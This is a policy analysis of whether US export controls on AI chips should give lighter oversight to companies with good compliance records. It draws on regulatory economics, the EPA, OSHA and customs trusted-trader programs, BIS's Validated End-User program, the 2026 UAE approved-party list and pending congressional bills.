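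The threat of losing future business is a good deterrent for ordinary smugglers. It is weaker when a government is behind the buyer, because a state can fund a front company for years and won't care if the company then loses its trusted status and future business. For buyers who might have a government behind them, checks on ownership and physical counts of the chips matter more than a good record.

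New companies have no record, so the rules must specify which group they start in. In the worked example, light status is worth about 30 to the firm. If new companies started in the light group, a firm that inspectors had just caught would close and reopen under another name whenever that cost less than 30, and the strict group would soon be nearly empty.

New companies, including honest ones, therefore have to start under the strict rules because of others' deception. An agency can soften this by considering the records of a new company's owners and directors. EU customs authorities face the same problem with their trusted traders. They normally review an applicant's last three years, but judge a younger company on the records available.

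A cheat can also buy a company that already has a good record. Status should therefore lapse when a company changes owners, at least until the agency has looked at the new one. This rule will still miss buyers who take control without becoming the registered owner.

Critics also expect large firms to get most of the benefits. A compliance department costs a company with 50 servers nearly as much as one with 5,000, and an agency short of staff would rather approve one large company than forty small ones. But size is not evidence of good conduct. Gray and Shadbegian found that large plants complied less often than small ones, and that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions.

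A large company has more legitimate business to lose, so it has a stronger reason to protect its status, but it can also lose track of more chips. Fitting the entry conditions for lighter oversight to a company's size would help. For example, a small data center could let inspectors count every chip it owns, which takes little work if there are only 200.

Harrington assumed that inspectors make no mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, discuss an earlier model by the economist Joseph Greenberg, in which habitual offenders go into a third group and can never leave. This greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake an honest firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the agency must again inspect everyone all the time. Permanently placing a company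 in that group may be right if it knowingly diverted chips, but makes little sense if it only misfiled a report.

Inspectors can count the servers in a data center, but the count won't show who has been using them from abroad. A company could pass every physical inspection while renting computing power to a customer that the rules forbid, so a record based on counts alone shows only that the company hasn't lost hardware.

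### Do companies respond to their status?

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who each chose 61 times between complying and violating and earned real money. Students in the light group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300.

When complying cost 200, a student in the strict group who considered only the current period would have violated, because the expected fine was only 150. Students in the strict group violated in 37% of their choices when being found complying by inspectors gave them a 90% chance of returning to the light group, and in 49% when it gave them a 10% chance. In theory, the violation rates should have been 0% and 100%.

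The prospect of better treatment changed behavior, though far less sharply than in Harrington's model. In the light group, the students behaved much as he predicted, violating nearly nine times in ten at the same compliance cost. Students also made mistakes, violating about one time in six even when compliance cost only 7 and violating was never profitable. Companies with lawyers presumably make fewer errors than students in a 45-minute session, but a tier is unlikely to eliminate violations even if its incentives are right.

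The best field evidence comes from air pollution enforcement. The EPA labels serious and repeat offenders as high priority violators, inspects them more and fines them more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this practice from records of inspections, fines, violations and investments at nearly all US plants in heavily polluting industries. The data contain about 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant in one quarter.

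One example is a Texas oil refinery where a valve wrongly left closed caused a leak in 2011. The refinery became a high priority violator, and in 2012 regulators doubled its fine for another small release. It left the category in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

The economists used these decisions to estimate how much plants would pay to avoid the label, then simulated what would happen without it. In their 2018 working paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that the label alone cost an average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter. In the published version, they estimated that if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly, pollution damage would rise by 164% with the same total fines, and that the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep pollution at the same level.

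These estimates come from simulations, so the size of the effect depends on how well the economists modeled the plants' decisions. Still, the effect is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount. Plants in good standing could still expect regular inspections, so the study supports harsher treatment of offenders much more than it supports leaving good companies alone.

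High compliance under weak fines, known as Harrington's puzzle, can also have other causes. In the model in *Regulatory Dealing*, the agency tolerates violations in some areas to win more compliance in others. Companies may also comply more than their incentives require. In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, Baris, Gupta and Araral ran laboratory sessions with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan and found far more compliance than theory predicts for people who are indifferent to risk. If many companies are honest or cautious, an agency that relaxes its rules will at first see good results that don't come from the design of its tiers.

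### Programs that reward good records

A chip tier might closely resemble the Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Since 1982, these programs have exempted workplaces with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects these workplaces after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

Admission was fairly demanding on paper, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A workplace needed a safety system that had been running for at least a year, no willful violations in the previous three years, and injury rates below the industry average in at least one of the three most recent years. A team of three to five people spent about four days on site before OSHA admitted a workplace, and OSHA reviewed the best-rated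 members again every three to five years. Trained volunteers from other member companies did parts of the reviews.

The programs grew from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, largely because OSHA wanted them to grow. The share of members with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28% to 39%, so a program of this kind need not be limited to large companies.

The trouble came after admission. GAO looked at all 30 member workplaces where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review each one and decide whether it should stay, but the program's files had no record of any action. One of these workplaces had seven serious safety violations related to the death. Some that no longer met the standard were still members. According to Senator Murray's office, the auditors also found that 12% of the member workplaces they looked at had injury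 or illness rates above their industry's average, and that one remained a member after three deaths in five years.

Nobody knew whether members were safer than other companies. Deaths at 30 of their workplaces in more than five years don't prove that they were more dangerous, and OSHA had no reliable study of the programs' effect. Some members had also reported injury rates that didn't match what OSHA saw on site. The threat of losing their status is supposed to keep members honest, but they had little reason to fear it because OSHA hardly ever followed up.

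In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Customs Service founded the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), under which importers, carriers and others who secure their supply chains get fewer cargo examinations. At first, Customs reduced its checks on members before visiting them to see whether their security measures existed. GAO criticized this in 2005, and in the SAFE Port Act of 2006 Congress divided importers into three tiers. Importers that have only passed a document review get limited benefits, those that have passed a site visit get more, and those that go beyond the minimum requirements get the most. Customs must visit members again at least every four years.

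This is a sensible design that BIS could copy, though it is unclear whether it makes trade safer. In 2017, about fifteen years after the program began, GAO reported that errors in its data prevented officials from telling how far members were getting the benefits they had earned. The data therefore couldn't show whether members were getting a reward worth protecting. The European Union has run a comparable program since 2008 for what it calls authorized economic operators. Applicants must have no serious or repeated breaches of customs or tax rules, and the United States and the EU have recognized each other's members since 2012. Similar recognition for chips would let a company in Germany use its European record with BIS, but BIS would then depend on inspections it did not conduct.

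The EPA's Performance Track had the opposite problem to OSHA's growing program, in that it attracted few members. The EPA called it its flagship voluntary program and offered recognition and lighter treatment to facilities that went beyond the law. The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (2014) reports that when the program closed after nearly a decade, it had 547 members out of hundreds of thousands of major polluting facilities. The EPA had spent a good deal of money and effort on recruiting them.

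Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, concluded that the program's members could not be shown to be top environmental performers. They differed from other facilities in their interest in outreach to government and community groups. An agency that asks companies to apply for trusted status and judges them on their applications should expect to attract the same kind of company, and some of the strongest applications will come from companies that hired someone to write them.

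The reward was probably too small. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, predicted that voluntary environmental programs would stay small because politics limits what the EPA can offer. Henderson, in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, similarly found in an online experiment with individuals that small rewards for honesty did nothing or backfired, while rare large rewards worked when combined with punishments.

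License-free access to advanced chips would be a very large reward, so a chip tier would attract plenty of applicants. The lesson from OSHA is therefore the more important one. When a status is worth more, a larger number of dishonest companies will try to get it, and the agency has to spend more on checking members after admitting them.

### Companies that report their own violations

A company's record can also include violations it has reported itself. Self-reports help an agency with few inspectors because they reveal violations it would never have found. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) sets out the theory. If a violator who confesses pays a fine equal to what it would expect to pay by staying silent, it has no more reason to violate than before, and the agency doesn't have to spend money investigating it.

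The EPA has run a large program on this principle since December 1995. A company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It still owes whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so it can't profit by violating on purpose and then confessing. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify, and neither do repeats of the same violation at the same facility within three years.

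About 1,500 facilities reported their own violations in 2005, a little over one in a thousand of those regulated by the EPA. Stafford found that the EPA had waived the whole penalty in 97% of the cases from 2001 to 2005 that had penalty data. An earlier study by Pfaff and Sanchirico found that most reported violations were paperwork failures. Companies may mostly commit minor violations, or they may report only the minor ones.

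In separate research, Stafford found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to face inspections later. She then added self-reporting to Harrington's model and distinguished accidental violations, such as a leaking tank, from deliberate ones. In this model, if the agency is more lenient with companies that report more violations, they look harder for accidental violations and report and repair more of them. Under reasonable conditions, though, some companies also commit more deliberate violations, because reporting the small ones keeps inspectors away from the large ones.

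A chip distributor could easily build a reputation for candor by reporting a few late filings every year while a pallet of servers goes missing. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. If disclosures also helped companies earn trusted status, BIS should keep counting those companies' servers.

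## The Validated End-User program and its data center version

The Validated End-User (VEU) program is the closest BIS has come to a tier based on a company's record. Officials examine a foreign company once, and if they approve it, its suppliers can ship it listed items without individual licenses. The program began with companies in China in 2007, long before BIS controlled AI chips. In October 2024 BIS added a version for data centers, and under the January 2025 rules a reliable Malaysian operator could have applied for it. BIS abolished the data center version in November 2026.

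### The original program

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) tightened trade with China by requiring sellers to get a license for about 20 kinds of product, including lasers and aircraft engines, if they knew that the Chinese buyer would put the products to military use. It also eased trade by letting buyers with a purely civilian business apply for validated status.

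Exporters could also apply on a customer's behalf, and US officials could propose candidates. An application had to list every address where the company would use the items and the control-list entry for each item it wanted to receive. BIS meant to approve only items that fitted the company's business, so a chemical plant could not get permission for chipmaking equipment. Items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons still needed a license.

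Officials considered whether an applicant had engaged only in civilian activities, had complied with US export controls, could meet the program's conditions, and agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. They also considered its relationships with US and foreign companies and its home government's export controls, so a company with a perfect record could still be rejected because of its partners or its government.

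The End-User Review Committee decides on applications. It is made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies as needed. The committee has 30 days to decide once all its members have the complete application, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more information. It must be unanimous to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one.

Before the first shipment, the supplier must obtain a certificate in which the validated company states how it will use the items and agrees to follow the program's conditions. Suppliers keep these records, and companies that reexport to a validated end-user report the quantities and values to BIS once a year. The validated company needs separate permission to send an item to another country. If it breaks the conditions, it can lose its place on the list and face the usual penalties for export violations.

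BIS received 57 comments on its proposal, and many commenters doubted that validated status was worth having. BIS would publish the names of validated companies, so an exporter that helped a customer apply would reveal that customer to competing exporters, who could then ship on the same terms. BIS replied that many Chinese buyers already had several US suppliers, and that all of those suppliers would benefit. That is good for US trade as a whole, but it gives each supplier a reason to wait for another to help the customer apply.

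Other commenters worried that a rejected applicant would end up on an informal blacklist. In response, BIS wrote into the regulation that a rejection creates no new license requirement and does not make the company ineligible for licenses. Some also predicted that China's commerce ministry would block the on-site reviews, and BIS could only promise to encourage the Chinese government to cooperate.

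One commenter wanted a "gold card" that would let trusted exporters ship certain products to any qualified customer in China. BIS refused because it wanted to decide for itself which customers were qualified. It also rejected an easier procedure for subsidiaries of US companies, saying all applicants should go through the same one. In November 2026 BIS took nearly the opposite position for the five countries it added to the license requirement, exempting recipients there that have a US parent, subject to monthly reports.

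BIS published the first approvals in *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007), four months after the program began, and opened the program to India the same month. The first five companies approved included SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing links to China's military industry, which SMIC denied. The committee may have judged SMIC correctly in 2007, but a company can change a great deal in thirteen years, so a status based on a company's record needs regular renewal.

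### What a data center had to show

The October 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security let data centers apply for validated status in countries where advanced chip exports already required a license, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but not in arms-embargoed countries. The status covered nearly everything on the Commerce Control List that a data center needs, except military items and items under missile technology or crime control restrictions.

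An applicant had to supply all the information the original program required, including an overview of its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It had to describe any business or corporate ties to anyone on the Entity List or on several other US sanctions and military end-user lists.

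In the security section, the applicant had to explain how it controlled physical access to each site and which staff could log in to the systems. It also needed a cybersecurity plan that met the relevant standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a plan for logging and monitoring activity, and a procedure for investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to explain how it checked the identities of its tenants, the customers who rent its machines.

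BIS also asked how much computing power each use of the data center required, which may have been one of the more useful questions. If a customer says it runs a hotel booking site but rents thousands of chips, an official who knows how much computing power such a site needs can see that something is wrong.

A company's application also required its national government to contact the US Commerce and State departments and assure them that the technology would be safe and secure. Slow diplomacy could therefore delay even a Saudi operator with excellent controls.

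The committee then weighed the company's compliance record, its ability to meet the conditions and its consent to inspections, much as in the original program. If the committee approved, BIS would send the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions. BIS could, for example, require a data center to bar anyone working for a party on the Entity List, or to keep the computing power it supplied to companies of concern below a set threshold. A similar limit on rented computing power now applies to all foreign data centers.

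A validated data center could move its chips only to its other approved sites, whereas the original program allowed transfers within the country. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, the data center also had to file a report every six months. Each report had to include an inventory of the items, when they arrived and who received them, how the data center was using its computing power, and a list of its customers and what each one used.

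BIS would have learned from these reports who was using the servers, which a physical inspection cannot show. But it would have relied on the data center's own account of its customers, and to check that account it would have needed access logs or payment records, and staff with time to read them.

### Universal and national status

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data center program in two. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies from the United States and its listed partners could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the restricted countries with one authorization. Companies from most other countries could apply only for national status, which covered a single country at a time.

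A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment of chips to a new data center. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator also needed universal status.

Companies with either status had to certify that they met security obligations, some of which would apply only from 15 January 2026. The standards drew on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. Meeting this baseline was expensive for a company that had never worked for the US government, but the big American cloud providers already met it for some of their services.

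BIS also limited where companies with universal status could put their chips. It set each limit as a share of the total AI computing power that the company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned.

| Location of the chips | Maximum share | For a company with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the partner group | 25% | 25,000 |
| Any one country outside the partner group | 7% | 7,000 |
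| All countries outside the United States (US companies only) | 50% | 50,000 |

A company would have needed data centers in at least four countries outside the partner group to use its whole 25% share, because three countries at 7% each make only 21%. To put 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, it would have needed about 143,000 in total. The limits were meant to keep most of the largest companies' computing power in the United States and partner countries, and they applied regardless of how well a company ran its data centers.

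National status limited how many chips each company could receive in each country. The White House put the limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the roughly 50,000 H100s that all companies without validated status could together receive under licenses in a middle-group country. Approval was therefore valuable to a Malaysian company with large plans, but even the best record would not have allowed it to build in Thailand under the same authorization. The location of a company's headquarters determined which of the two programs it could enter, and its record helped determine whether it was admitted.

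### No known approval

There is no public sign that BIS ever approved a data center. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS was to list each approved data center by name and location in the EAR, but no such entry is known. BIS might have sent an approval letter without updating the list, but that is unlikely because suppliers would have relied on the list to know whom they could ship to without a license.

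Companies could apply to the program from 2 October 2024, while BIS was still preparing further rules and guidance, but the Diffusion Rule changed the terms only about fifteen weeks later. In May 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and suspending its enforcement. After that, an applicant would have had to hand over its customer list and ask its government to negotiate with Washington for a status whose terms came from an abandoned rule.

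The program has no enforcement history, and it is not clear how many operators would have accepted its conditions, so nobody knows whether the design would have worked. Holland & Knight and Katten both report that BIS formally removed it in November 2026, along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

The original program remains, but only companies in China and India can use it, so it does not help data centers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. It has also been shrinking. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS removed three entities from the program in December 2024, in a rule that added 140 others to the Entity List. The next removals affected some of the largest chip plants in China.

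### Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. When BIS restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two South Korean companies a one-year exemption. A year later it used the VEU program to make the exemption open-ended, so their plants could receive approved US equipment without a license for each shipment.

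In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the Validated End-User list, along with Intel's former company in Dalian, which SK hynix had bought. The removal took effect on 31 December 2025, after 120 days' notice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Limits on Exports of Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology to China* mentions press reports that BIS would remove a fourth company, TSMC's subsidiary in Nanjing.

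The Commerce Department described the arrangement as a loophole left by the Biden administration that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it did not accuse Samsung or SK hynix of breaking any conditions. It said it would grant licenses to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Just before the status ended, the press reported that the United States had approved annual licenses covering the equipment the two companies would need in 2026.

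The plants could keep working, but the companies now have to predict a year's needs and ask for approval in advance, and a new administration or a trade dispute could change the decision. They lost their old status through no fault of their own and could not have prevented it.

This weakens the incentive that a record-based tier is supposed to create. Suppose validated status saves a company $1 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that saving is worth about $20 million today if it is permanent. If there is a 10% chance each year that a policy change will end it, it is worth less than $7 million. The company then has about a third as much reason to spend money on protecting its status, even if BIS catches every violation.

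There is a case for the government's decision, however. A chip plant in China is under Chinese jurisdiction whoever owns it. BIS also has to be able to reassess a country or a technology, because what officials were willing to allow in China in 2023 may look more sensitive a few years later. An annual license limits how much a company can receive before the next review, which is a sensible precaution even with a company that has behaved well.

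BIS could avoid treating a policy change like a punishment. For example, it could remove a company at once for diverting chips, but promise several years' notice, or a guaranteed license for existing operations, when it removes a company for other reasons. The 120 days' notice that Samsung and SK hynix received is short for companies that plan chip plants years ahead. But a promise by BIS might not bind the next administration unless Congress wrote it into law.

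### One review or many licenses

BIS estimated in 2007 that an applicant needs 58 minutes to prepare and submit a license form, and that the records and reports for validated status would take 30 minutes per submission. It thought the program could save US exporters as much as several million dollars a year. The time estimates probably understate the work for both licenses and validated status, since they leave out most of the legal advice and supporting documents.

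The Commerce Department expected the withdrawal of Samsung's and SK hynix's Validated End-User status to add about 1,000 license applications a year. At 58 minutes each, the forms would take around 970 hours, or half a year's work for one person. That hardly matters to a company that spends billions on a plant. The wait and the risk of refusal matter far more. The extra applications are a serious burden for BIS, because officials in several departments may have to review each one.

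Qualifying would have been much more burdensome for a data center than for a factory in the original program. Suppose the application took 3,000 hours of staff time, the reports and inspections took 500 hours a year, and each ordinary license application took 50 hours, including its supporting documents. Over five years the status would take 5,500 hours, as much as 110 license applications, or 22 a year. A license can cover everything on a purchase order, so a small operator that buys chips twice a year would be better off with licenses. The status would save a good deal of work for a cloud company that adds servers at many sites every month.

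These numbers are illustrative, but the real ones would probably lead to the same conclusion, because most of the cost of applying does not depend on how many chips a company buys. The program would have attracted large operators, including many that already had security teams and lawyers who knew the EAR.

A mistake also puts more chips at risk under validated status. If BIS wrongly licenses one order from a dishonest data center that buys 1,000 H100s a month, it loses control of 1,000 chips and can refuse the next application. If it wrongly validates the same data center, 6,000 chips could arrive before the first six-monthly report is due, and that report may be false. A low quantity limit in the first year would reduce the possible loss.

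## Named companies that need no license: the United Arab Emirates list and bills in Congress

Companies can no longer apply for validated status for a data center, but in one country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a company can still get onto a list of approved recipients. Since July 2026, BIS has named the parties there that may receive AI chips without a license.

BIS created the list (Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR) in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register final rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains the closest US partners in export control. Sellers can normally ship advanced chips to a country in that group without a license, unless the buyer has a parent in a restricted country. For the UAE, BIS still requires a license unless the ultimate consignee (the final recipient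 abroad) and all the end users are on the list.

Chip exports to the UAE had needed licenses because the country was in Country Group D:4. The same rule removed it from that group, so BIS named the UAE in the license requirement. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes the result as the same requirement that applied under the old status.

BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the promotion. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati help during the US campaign that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also credited the UAE with a working system of export controls and noted that a BIS officer is stationed there, but it did not base the promotion on any company's conduct.

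### Who is on the list

The list has three groups, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026).

| Approved party | AI chips without a license | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

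License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets close partners receive certain military, satellite and dual-use items without individual licenses. It mainly helps the American companies with construction, since they can bring in controlled thermal cameras to guard a data center.

The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can receive 1,000 H100s without a license, but the state oil company needs one.

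The condition about end users matters when one company holds chips for another. The seller needs no license if Core42 buys servers for its own data center, but it does need one if Core42 takes delivery of servers that a bank in Dubai will own and use, because the bank is not on the list. If the bank only rents time on Core42's servers, it receives no hardware, and on BIS's traditional view it is not an end user of the chips. The list controls who holds the chips much better than who benefits from them, so control over who benefits depends on the November limit on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries.

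Distributors and shippers don't have to be on the list. A trader in Dubai can handle servers bound for Core42, but it can't build up unsold stock without a license, because the seller must know that the final recipient is approved. Separate rules on forbidden uses and users, such as the Entity List, still apply after approval.

Unlike the data center version of the Validated End-User program, the supplement requires no security plan, inventory report, customer list or consent to inspections. If G42 has such duties, they come from its licenses or from agreements between the U.S. and UAE governments. BIS left the address column blank, and G42 can take delivery at any of its addresses in the UAE.

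BIS expected the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year. At just under 30 minutes per form, it estimated the saving at 25 hours, or $950. It also estimated that a submission under a license exception takes an hour and a half, so if each of those applications became one such submission, the paperwork would take 75 hours instead of 25. The main benefit is that an approved company can buy a very large number of chips without waiting for permission.

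### G42's 270 days

G42 is a state-backed AI group in Abu Dhabi whose investors include Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake. Core42 is G42's cloud business. Their approval lasts 270 days, from 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027.

BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the two companies must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such language and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 has said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all the requirements.

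Under the supplement, the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. The supplement does not mention becoming a US company, so G42 could become one and still need BIS to act before the deadline.

The two readings would have very different effects. Incorporating in Delaware takes a few days and leaves the same people in charge, while a sale to an American parent would put G42's owner within reach of US enforcement. BIS would not learn from either change whether G42 has looked after its chips.

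The 270-day expiry lets BIS check G42's shipment history before it decides again, and it gives G42 a reason to avoid violations. However, the supplement does not limit how many chips G42 can receive in the meantime.

### What earlier Gulf licenses required

Before the list existed, chips went to the Gulf under individual licenses with conditions. In December 2024, press reports said the Commerce Department had approved chips for a Microsoft-run data center in the UAE. Microsoft reportedly had to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List.

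In November 2025, the department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. That is roughly equivalent to 120,000 H100s per company, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let a whole middle-group country buy under ordinary licenses over three years. The approvals require both companies to meet strict security and reporting requirements, and the department said BIS would monitor compliance.

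It did not publish those requirements in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much G42 has to report about the chips it now receives without a license. License conditions normally continue to apply to chips received under that license, so G42 may have stricter duties for its older servers than for identical newer ones. The July rule included no such list for Saudi Arabia.

UAE buyers not on the list still need licenses, and it is unclear how favorably BIS reviews their applications. Under the October 2023 scheme, a UAE buyer without a parent in a restricted country had a presumption of approval. BIS kept the same license requirement in July, which suggests that it kept the presumption too, but it did not say so in the rule. BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving one unlisted company, the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX. That promise would add little if every unlisted buyer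 already had a presumption of approval, so other buyers have reason not to rely on one until BIS confirms it.

### How other companies can apply

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS normally uses these opinions to tell exporters how a rule applies to a planned transaction, but here the opinion decides whether a company gets a lasting status. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant the decision and, if the company is approved, start adding it to the list.

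The Defense and Energy departments have no stated role, although their officials sit on the committee that had to approve a company's validated status unanimously. A single decision-maker is faster, but military objections may carry less weight.

BIS will assess each applicant case by case, in light of US national security and foreign policy interests, "including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record." The passage is about License Exception STA, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* treats the standard as also covering chips. BIS has not explained how it will measure compliance capabilities or track record. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* says there are few details about the process.

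A company can develop capabilities, such as screening its customers or controlling who logs in to its servers, fairly quickly by hiring staff and installing software. A track record is what it has done with controlled goods in the past, so it can only build one by handling such goods while someone checks.

This is a problem for a new data center company, which may never have owned a controlled chip. BIS could consider the records of its owners and managers and treat its first licensed order as a trial. Suppose a new operator in Dubai gets a license for 1,000 servers, and the BIS officer in the UAE asks to see 60 of them, chosen at random by serial number. If 50 of the 1,000 are missing, the officer has about a 96% chance of discovering at least one missing server. A few such visits in the first year would give BIS a record by which to judge the company.

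BIS can't do all this within the 30 days it has for a decision, so the evidence has to exist when the company applies. When BIS licenses a new operator's first order, it should tell the operator which records it will want to see later, including access logs as well as serial numbers.

### Did any listed company earn its place?

No name on the list is clearly there because of its compliance record. The government agencies are there because the UAE is a military partner. The eight American companies are all headquartered in the United States, and BIS did not cite the compliance history of any of them. Microsoft had already handled licensed chips in the UAE, but Apple, which does not rent out computing power, has the same status. The approval also covers all of these companies' subsidiaries, including any they buy or set up later.

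American nationality alone does not exempt a company from the license requirement, however. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, would have to apply for a license in the UAE, but in Malaysia it could receive the same chips without one if the seller filed monthly reports. This is odd because the UAE is in the more favored country group. The difference probably arose because BIS wrote the two rules four months apart, under different political pressures.

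G42 has the best claim to have earned its place on the list. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 because of its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing and soon said that it had sold its Chinese investments. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement that involved both governments. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) gives the response of Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, to criticism of the July rule. Core42 bases its case on that agreement and on what it calls its "regulated technology environment".

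G42's break with China suggests that the prospect of American chips can change what a company does. But this is only one case, and G42 was under pressure from two governments and a large investor at the time. The July rule also describes the approvals as part of the AI cooperation framework that the United States and the UAE agreed on in May 2025. Another Emirati company with equally good controls but no role in that diplomacy would have had to apply for a license.

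### Bills for "trusted" American companies

Some members of Congress want lighter export rules for American companies in nearly every country. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, which mainly concerned sales to China, would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to a country of concern. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill also exempted exports by "trusted United States persons" to some other countries, if the chips stayed under US control and the company met conditions on security and ownership.

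The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, introduced by Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others, has a similar exemption. A chip could go to any country outside the restricted ones without a license if a trusted American company or its subsidiary would own and control it once it was running. The bill's main provisions would require individual licenses for advanced chips going to countries of concern and give Congress at least 30 days' notice before Commerce approved one.

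BIS would write the standards for trusted status within 90 days, after asking for public comment, but the bill sets minimum requirements. A company would need reasonable security measures covering its buildings, networks, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips. It would also need robust checks on its customers. It could not place a majority of its computing power outside the United States, and it would have to prefer suppliers that support American chip manufacturing. Each year, it would have to pass an audit or provide a signed attestation that it complies.

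Investors based in countries of concern could together hold no more than 10% of the company, directly or indirectly. Suppose a fund in Shanghai owns 40% of a holding company that owns 20% of an American cloud provider. If BIS multiplies the shares along the chain, the fund has an 8% stake. A second Chinese investor with 3% would bring the total to 11%, over the cap. The cap would cover investors that a headquarters test misses, but not a lender or a large customer with influence over the company.

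| | UAE list | Exclusion for US companies in five countries | AI OVERWATCH exemption, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Parties that BIS names | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent | US companies that BIS designates |
| Limit on quantity | None | None | At most half of the company's computing power abroad |
| Routine checks | None in the supplement | Monthly reports by the exporter | Annual audit or attestation |
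| Past conduct | Considered for new applicants | Not considered | Not mentioned |

The bill's half-abroad limit is looser than the Diffusion Rule's limit for Malaysia. An American company with universal validated status and 100,000 H100s could have put 7,000 of them there under the rule, and could put 50,000 there under the bill.

The bill's conditions for "trusted" status do not cover past violations of export rules, so a company with several violations could qualify by writing good procedures and signing an attestation. The bill also requires BIS to set up a process for granting the status but does not mention one for revoking it. BIS could fill both gaps, because the conditions are only a minimum, but it would have 90 days to do so, compared with the eighteen months it took to replace the Diffusion Rule.

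### Where the bills stand

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The separate House bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 31 October 2025, which was still its latest action in April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

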